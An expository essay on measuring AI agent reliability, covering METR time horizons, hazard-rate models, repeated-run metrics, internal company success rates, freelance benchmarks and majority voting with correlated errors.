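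METR needed the new tasks because the old suite had become too easy. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those. Estimates below 16 hours were already very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace.

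The trend also applies mainly to work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included some that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Ord's half-life model

A time horizon is a length at a fixed reliability, while a count of nines is a reliability at a fixed length. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), connected the two with the simplest available assumption, the constant hazard rate that METR also used for Tesla's software. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human working time, an agent's chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

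S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two one-hour stretches in a row.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 of it, and each further tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times shorter.

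The same formula gives the rate at which an agent's errors fall on a task of fixed length. When the task length t is much shorter than the horizon T₅₀, the error rate is about 0.69 × t/T₅₀, so doubling the horizon halves the errors. A tenfold cut takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is 23 months (Ord rounds it to two years) at the first paper's doubling time of seven months, and 12 months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. On this model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about 1% of the time on a 23-minute task, and at the current rate its successor a year later will fail about 0.1% of the time.

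Doubling the horizon roughly halves the error rate only when errors are already rare. For a task as long as the original horizon, doubling the horizon lowers the error rate from 50% to 29%, a gain of 0.23 nines instead of the 0.30 that halving would give.

If both the half-life model and METR's trend are right, agents gain nines at equal intervals, though not necessarily for equal work.

Ord found that the half-life curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. But it did not fit METR's human testers, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, would be 0.4%, not the 6.25% Ord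 gave. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human results mix strong and weak programmers.

### Hamilton's correction

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

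S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If the shape parameter *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their *k* values were no closer to the human value.

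Ord accepted the correction within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant half-life. He was convinced because the curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's better fit was less persuasive, since an extra adjustable parameter always improves the fit somewhat.

If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent with the same 50% horizon is more reliable on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but less reliable on short ones, because more of the failures come near the start. The error rate on a short task is about 0.69 × (t/T₅₀)^k, where t is the task's length, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and k is the shape parameter. With a shape of 0.7, doubling the horizon removes 38% of the errors instead of half. A tenfold cut in errors then takes 3.3/0.7, or about 4.7, doublings, and requiring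 each further nine of reliability makes the horizon 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times shorter.

The table compares the curves. The last two columns assume that the shape or slope stays the same while the horizon grows.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Shrinkage for each further nine | Months per nine, 7-month doubling | Months per nine, 3.6-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
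| Constant hazard | 1/3.1 of T₅₀ | 1/69 | 10-fold | 23 | 12 |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | 1/5.0 | 1/200 | 14-fold | 27 | 14 |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 1/5.0 | 1/420 | 27-fold | 33 | 17 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1/6.6 | 1/1,160 | 46-fold | 39 | 20 |

The second and third curves agree at 50% and 80%, the two success rates METR reports, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of four. The gap can be wider in fits to real data, where Ord gives a 99% horizon for the Weibull curve that is one-twentieth of the logistic curve's. The data hardly favour either curve. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of 14 models, with the logistic slightly ahead overall, and estimated that telling them apart on very easy tasks could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

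There is little reason to trust the fits far from the data. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the human curve implies that professional programmers would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. That is absurd, so the Weibull curve must become inaccurate at some point as tasks get shorter, at least for people. It may also underestimate how reliable agents are on short tasks.

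### Whether errors become more likely during a run

Mittal (September 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Hamilton in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine models on artificial tasks with a known number of steps, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. A program checked the answers, and the analysis covered 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with the number of steps roughly as a constant hazard rate predicts. But average accuracy per step dropped during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard rate.

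That drop is weak evidence for a rising hazard. A hazard rate is the chance of failing next, given no failure so far, but the accuracy figures include steps taken after an error. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall during a run even if the hazard rate never changed. If every run had the same constant hazard and no agent ever recovered, accuracy would have fallen from 58% to about 5%. The much smaller drop suggests that some agents did recover, or that the average combined some very good runs with some very bad ones.

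The study's most realistic task provides better evidence. The agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to reveal each link. The table shows the four models that succeeded at least 93% of the time with four steps. It also gives each model's predicted success rate at 16 steps, calculated from its result at eight by assuming the same chance of failure at every step.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
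| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

The first three models did worse at 16 steps than a constant hazard predicts, and Qwen's model did far worse. GPT-4o-mini's success rate collapsed earlier, between four and eight steps. All the success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, and only the largest gaps mean much. These models are also old and mostly small by late-2026 standards. Still, on this one kind of task, failures became more likely as the chain got longer.

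Mittal also tested a common explanation, that agents fail because the record of earlier steps becomes too long to use. Shortening the record made the success rate fall faster, so on these tasks the number of steps mattered more than the amount of text. In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one output that the software could not read as an action, and this happened more often in longer runs.

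#### Pooling easy and hard tasks

The two results can both be right, because Hamilton inferred the hazard rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, using METR's records of whether each run succeeded. He did not observe agents partway through a task. Ord had warned in his first essay that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Agents soon fail on the hard tasks, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs still going.

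A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard rate of one failure per hour and the other half one per ten hours, and neither rate changes during a task. The agent's success rate on a random task of length *t* hours is

S(t) = ½e^(−t) + ½e^(−t/10)

The 50% horizon is 1.8 hours and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes, a ratio of 4.1. A Weibull curve fitted through those two points would have a shape parameter of 0.81, which would suggest that the hazard rate falls, although it is constant within every task.

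METR's tasks do vary this much in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) looked for the same pattern across 26 AI models. If only a task's length mattered and each attempt were independent, a model's attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time, so a task's difficulty for a particular model depends on a lot besides its length.

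Mittal's projections also show the effect. The average success rate is 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100. With the average reliability per step of 61%, the constant-hazard formula would give only 2% at eight steps, so the projections presumably average many separate curves, some of them for models that hardly ever fail. Anyone who saw only the averages would calculate a hazard rate of about 10% per step for the first eight steps and 0.6% after that. The averages therefore imply a falling hazard across a mixture of tasks and models, even though the same study finds that hazards rise within runs.

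Pooling is therefore a good explanation of the conflict, though it may not be a complete one. Settling that would require records of when agents go wrong during METR's tasks. The answer affects forecasts because pooling and a true Weibull curve imply different horizons at high reliability. In the example with two kinds of task, the 99% horizon is 1/98 of the 50% horizon, but each further nine shortens it only tenfold, as in Ord's original model. A true Weibull curve with a shape of 0.81 would shorten it 17-fold for each nine. If pooling explains the low shapes, agents start with fewer nines on short tasks than Ord first calculated but may then gain them at his original pace, one a year at the current doubling time. With a wider spread of difficulty, that pace would begin only at higher reliability.

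### From 80% to 99%

METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates. In the March 2025 paper, the doubling times were 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%.

If all horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons should stay constant. Kwa and colleagues estimate this ratio at about five. The table gives the ratio for five models and the Weibull shape parameter that would produce it.

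| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Weibull shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 20 min | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 tasks | 320 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.56 |

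The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord. Those for o3, GPT-5 and the 80% horizon of Opus 4 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the first estimate for Opus 4.5. The other 50% horizons come from METR's January update. A METR researcher quoted the 42-minute figure in a forum discussion, apparently for the same model. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates, so all the ratios are approximate.

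The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon initially appeared to rise sharply. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the first estimate for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold but the 80% horizon only 1.8-fold. On those figures, agents' ability to complete longer tasks some of the time was improving much faster than their dependability on short ones.

Most of that rise may be noise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, so one or two extra successes could change a horizon considerably. In a note, METR (2026) says it has no idea whether the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If it was 3.5 hours, it was exactly five times the 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Ord had also expected the new model to have a much lower, more human-like shape parameter, and was puzzled when Hamilton's updated fit showed a value similar to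 those of other agents.

Nguyen and Fithian provide a better test because they used all the models at once. They fitted curves to some groups of tasks and checked how well these predicted the others. On 11 of 12 measures, giving every model the same slope, and hence the same ratio, predicted better than giving each its own. METR's expectation is therefore reasonable between 50% and 80%.

The pattern is much less certain beyond 80% reliability, partly because even the 80% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time, depends on the method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimated separate horizons for tasks of average difficulty for their length and tasks picked at random. Random tasks include some unusually hard ones, which lower the success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon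 was about 110 minutes for average tasks and five minutes for random ones. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes.

A buyer would care about the random task, but the five-minute figure is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR replied that the analysis treats experts' guesses of task length as measured times. The statistician recalled that only about 60% of such guesses are within a factor of three of the measured time. The statistician's own model, which allows for this error, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

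Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take a person two minutes are about as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be 23 minutes with a constant hazard, eight minutes on METR's logistic curve and four minutes on the Weibull curve with shape 0.7. At all three lengths, a task's length hardly predicts whether a model will fail, so a 99% horizon there would mean little even if METR measured it precisely.

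In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% "a low bar" and argues that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. He also notes, correctly, that no data exist at 95% or 99%. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at even one task length would take about 300 different tasks without a failure, more than METR's whole 2026 suite. Repeating the same tasks six times adds little, because the repeats usually have the same outcome.

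His stronger conclusion goes too far. The 80% horizon has kept growing, which would not have happened if longer horizons had come only from occasional successes on hard tasks. All the curves that fit the data also imply fewer errors on short tasks as the 50% horizon grows, though their estimates of the time needed for each tenfold cut in errors range from 12 to 20 months. That range applies to tasks like METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

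None of these curves includes an error floor, but Hamilton suspects that even the best systems sometimes fail at random, however easy the task is. If an agent failed on 1% of all tasks regardless of length, its 50% and 80% horizons would hardly change, but it would have no 99% horizon, and it would never reach 99.9% reliability however many times its 50% horizon doubled.

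## AI agents on repeated runs and in everyday work

A time horizon averages an agent's success over many tasks and attempts, so very different agents can have the same average. One agent with 80% success may get each task right four times in five, while another may always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. A business that needs the same job done every day could give the second agent the tasks it has mastered, but it couldn't leave the first unsupervised on any task.

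### Success once and success every time

Researchers separate these cases by running an agent several times on the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Testers calculate both for each task and average over the tasks. The table shows three invented agents that all succeed on 80% of attempts.

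| Chance of success on each task | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 99.5% | 54% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

The agent in the top row has 3.5 nines of reliability if only one of five runs has to succeed, and less than 0.2 if all five have to.

Pass@k suits work that can be checked quickly and dependably, such as code with good automatic tests, because the user can discard failed runs. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time. Pass^k suits work in which every run takes effect, such as issuing refunds. An agent that does one job each working day needs 3.4 nines per run to have a 90% chance of completing a 250-day year without a failure. Where nobody can check the answers, a vote across several runs may recover part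 of the difference between pass@k and pass^k.

Real agents fall between the top and bottom rows. A model's repeated attempts at one task usually all succeed or all fail, as Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks. Putting an agent's average success rate into the formulas therefore overestimates pass@k and underestimates pass^k.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The most detailed study of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from mid-2026.

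The study tested the agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

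Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Most of the remaining variation therefore came from small differences in how the computers ran the model. The researchers also repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool faults injected at a rate of 20%, and with renamed fields and changed data formats. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was, and they had a language model check for broken rules. From these results they calculated twelve measures in four groups.

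| Quality | What the study scored | Change in newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | whether runs of the same task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | little improvement |
| Robustness | the share of accuracy that survives faults, new formats or rewording | most already near the maximum for faults and formats, modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | how well stated confidence matches actual success | better calibrated, but no steady gain in telling successes from failures |
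| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | far fewer violations |

The score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% sure and fails loses 0.81 on that task. The safety score is 1 − vs, where *v* is the share of tasks with a violation and *s* is the average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high.

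The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

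Some of the qualities in that average improved much more than others. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. From run to run, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most models coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

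Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

#### Why the score differs from a count of nines

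The study defines reliability separately from accuracy, while a count of nines is the error rate on a logarithmic scale. An agent whose error rate falls from 50% to 5% has gained a nine, even if its reliability score stays the same. The finding is therefore compatible with a rapid fall in errors.

A model that fails a task every time also gets a perfect consistency score. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. If the weaker model improved from 10% to 50%, its score would drop from 0.64 to zero even though its failure rate had nearly halved. This could explain part of the small models' good results and part of the flat trend, even if models do not differ in how many ways they can solve a task.

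The robustness scores have a similar weakness, because they measure the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps. An agent whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90.25% when someone rewords the instructions keeps 95% of its accuracy but makes almost twice as many errors.

The tests also have too few tasks to show high reliability. By the rule of three, passing all 26 τ-bench tasks would show only that an agent's error rate was below about 11%, and repeating the same tasks adds little evidence. Faulty tasks distorted the results. On the full set of 50 tasks, agents looked worse at predicting their own success because a confident correct answer counts as overconfidence when the answer key is wrong.

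Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that the same models could produce different results with other software around them. The newest models they tested also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of that month. Their case for separate scores is strongest where an agent works alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but it can't safely replace that person if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

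### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In 2026 OpenAI began to publish how often agents complete the work its researchers give them. It applies an AI classifier to records of the researchers' sessions with coding agents to judge whether the agent succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken. In OpenAI's September report, which excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, success rates rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths.

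According to the same report, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still involved at least one human intervention.

In the November update, OpenAI reported that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents did much better at some kinds of work than at others. The figures below come from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which also covers the update.

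| Kind of work | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for running finished models | 25% |

Even the best of these is only 0.7 nines. Researchers evidently value the agents anyway. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 respondents to an internal survey preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. An agent that often fails can still save a researcher time if its failures are quick to spot and rerun. But work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

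Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a pace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where agents have taken over parts of it.

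### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with what METR's benchmark would predict. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For later models, he estimates the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of a model's ability, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with about every five points. The resulting predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He adds that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon has lagged behind METR's trend since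 June.

OpenAI's percentages make the low figure believable. Suppose the two groups of tasks typically take three and six hours. If the hazard rate were constant, a success rate of 46% at three hours would mean 21% at six, but the actual rate is 35%. Success depends only weakly on length, so short tasks also fail fairly often. A Weibull curve through the two October results has a shape parameter of about 0.43 and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes before any adjustment. This check is rough because it extends the curve from hours down to minutes.

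The same percentages imply that the length of task agents could complete at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. In March they succeeded on 23% of tasks of two to four hours, and in October they succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. If success keeps falling by about 11 percentage points each time tasks double in length, the length they could manage roughly quadrupled, doubling every three and a half months. Kinniment and colleagues report almost the same pace on METR's tests. Naam's claim of slow growth concerns the 80% horizon since June, so he could still be right if agents improved mainly on long tasks that they used to fail.

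#### Changes in the work people hand over

Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as models improve. OpenAI found that its staff gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this shift, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. If so, success rates understate how fast agents are improving.

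The bias can also make agents' progress look greater than it is. OpenAI warned that some of its reported improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae. People may learn what agents are good at and do the rest themselves, just as Tesla owners may learn which junctions to avoid. Asking agents to repeat a fixed set of real tasks every few months would separate this effect from improvement in the agents themselves, which the companies' session records can't do.

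#### Ambiguous requests

Requests that nobody could fulfil as written set a minimum error rate, which affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If the hazard rate is constant and one request in ten is impossible, the 50% horizon shrinks by 15% and the 80% horizon by 47%. If one request in five is impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

Naam says that uncertainty about his adjustment changes none of his overall conclusions. The uncertainty probably does affect the exact ratio. A constant share of bad requests would shorten every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it would not slow the horizon's growth. Growth would slow if the share increased, which could happen if people write vaguer requests as they come to trust agents more.

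Leaving out ambiguous requests makes the test fairer to the model but less realistic, because agents have to handle such requests in real work. A good human assistant would ask the user to clarify.

#### How fast an expert works

The benchmark and the companies may also measure human time differently. The people METR timed were new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular work could be up to ten times faster. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might then count as one hour inside OpenAI.

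Applying the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold. At METR's current pace, the smaller gaps equal six or seven months of progress instead of a year and a half. But the correction is valid only if the companies' estimates refer to someone who already knows the work. OpenAI describes the estimates as the time a human would take, which could also mean a newcomer.

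Despite these objections, Naam's main point holds that agents are much less dependable on the work people give them than on METR's self-contained tasks. His ratios are less certain, because differences in how each side measures human time may account for up to a factor of ten. His claim about growth is weaker still, because it rests on only a few months of data and a changing mix of tasks.

### Freelance projects

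Scores on another measure of everyday work have risen much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

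The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but this added only 0.22 nines because nines depend on failures, which fell from 97.5 to 58.7 per 100 projects. When an agent fails nearly all the time, even a large relative gain in success removes few failures.

Counting errors per project misses much of the progress at this stage. If a project consists of many independent steps, each with the same small chance of failure, that chance is proportional to −ln(S), where *S* is the success rate on the whole project. For the Remote Labor Index, −ln(S) fell from 3.69 to 0.88, which implies that errors per step fell 4.2-fold, regardless of how many steps a project has. The table applies the same calculation to OpenAI's results.

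| Work | Success rate | Months | Nines gained per job | Nines gained per step | Months per nine, per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance projects | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 21 |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 25 |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 24 |

Measured per step, all three take roughly two years for each tenfold cut in errors. The agreement may be partly luck, because real steps are not independent, some projects are far harder than others, and each row is based on two measurements. Still, counting errors per step explains how OpenAI's agents could handle tasks about four times as long in October as in March without becoming much more dependable. Their success depends only weakly on task length, so handling tasks four times as long required cutting errors per step by only about half.

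To succeed on 90% of freelance projects, agents would have to cut their failures almost sixfold, a further gain of 0.77 nines. Part of that gain may be impossible for anyone, since a second freelancer of equal skill would presumably also do worse than the first on some projects.

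## Combining several model runs to reduce errors

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it. A developer can run the same model several times and take the majority answer, or split a job into small steps and vote on each one. If software can test the answers, the system can also discard bad ones and try again. These methods use computing time instead of research effort, so developers can calculate how much computing time each tenfold cut in errors requires.

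### The price of a nine by voting

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each run is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three runs is wrong if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Five runs give an error rate of 0.86%, seven give 0.27% and nine give 0.09%. In this case, it follows from the mathematics that each tenfold cut in errors takes about the same number of extra runs, four or five, no matter how many cuts came before.

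Each time two more runs are added to a majority vote, the error rate is multiplied by roughly the same factor, which is close to 4p(1−p), where *p* is the error rate of a single run. The number of extra runs needed to cut errors tenfold therefore depends heavily on how accurate the model already is.

| Error rate per run | Extra runs per nine |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 113 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 20% | 10 |
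| 10% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1.4 |

When a question has two possible answers, voting doesn't reduce errors if each run is wrong 50% of the time, and it adds errors if runs are wrong more often than that. Voting can still help at these error rates when there are many possible wrong answers, because the wrong runs may disagree with each other and the right answer can then win with less than half the votes.

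How the system counts votes also affects the error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes teams in which three lead agents each collect three votes and pass on only the majority. When each run is wrong 10% of the time, this arrangement fails on 0.23% of cases, while counting all nine votes together fails on 0.09%. The leads report a 2–1 vote the same way as a 3–0 vote, so the final count doesn't include the margins.

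### Cases that mislead every run

Suppose each run is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but every run gets the same 1% of cases wrong and errors on the rest are independent.

| Runs | Error rate, all errors independent | Error rate, 1% of cases mislead every run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

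The first few runs help almost as much as before, but adding more runs can't bring the error rate below 1%. A developer who tested only votes among three runs might not notice the difference.

A case can cause this even if some runs get it right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases on which a run is more likely to be wrong than right. If a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

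### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since accurate models that answer a mislabelled question correctly are all marked wrong for the same answer.

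Li and Hai (2026) partly avoided that problem in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* by planting some of the mistakes themselves. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items such as maths solutions with an arithmetic slip and programs with a bug, and collected 174,384 votes. Repeated runs of one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote of three runs hardly improved the results. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

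Li and Hai also derive the error rate that a very large committee of equally good models would approach. If each model is right with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the limit is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would reduce an error rate of 10% only to 4.9%, a gain of 0.3 nines. Models that start at 1% would reach 0.13%, a gain of almost 0.9. Better models therefore benefit more from voting at the same correlation, but Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that the correlation also rises.

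Another way to express the problem is to convert a committee into the number of independent votes it is worth. For *n* votes with an average correlation *r* between their errors, this is

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

which can never exceed 1/r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. The panel's error rate was 28%, compared with an average of 32% for its members, so nine runs gained 0.06 nines. Kohli's simulation of independent votes predicted an error rate of about 6%.

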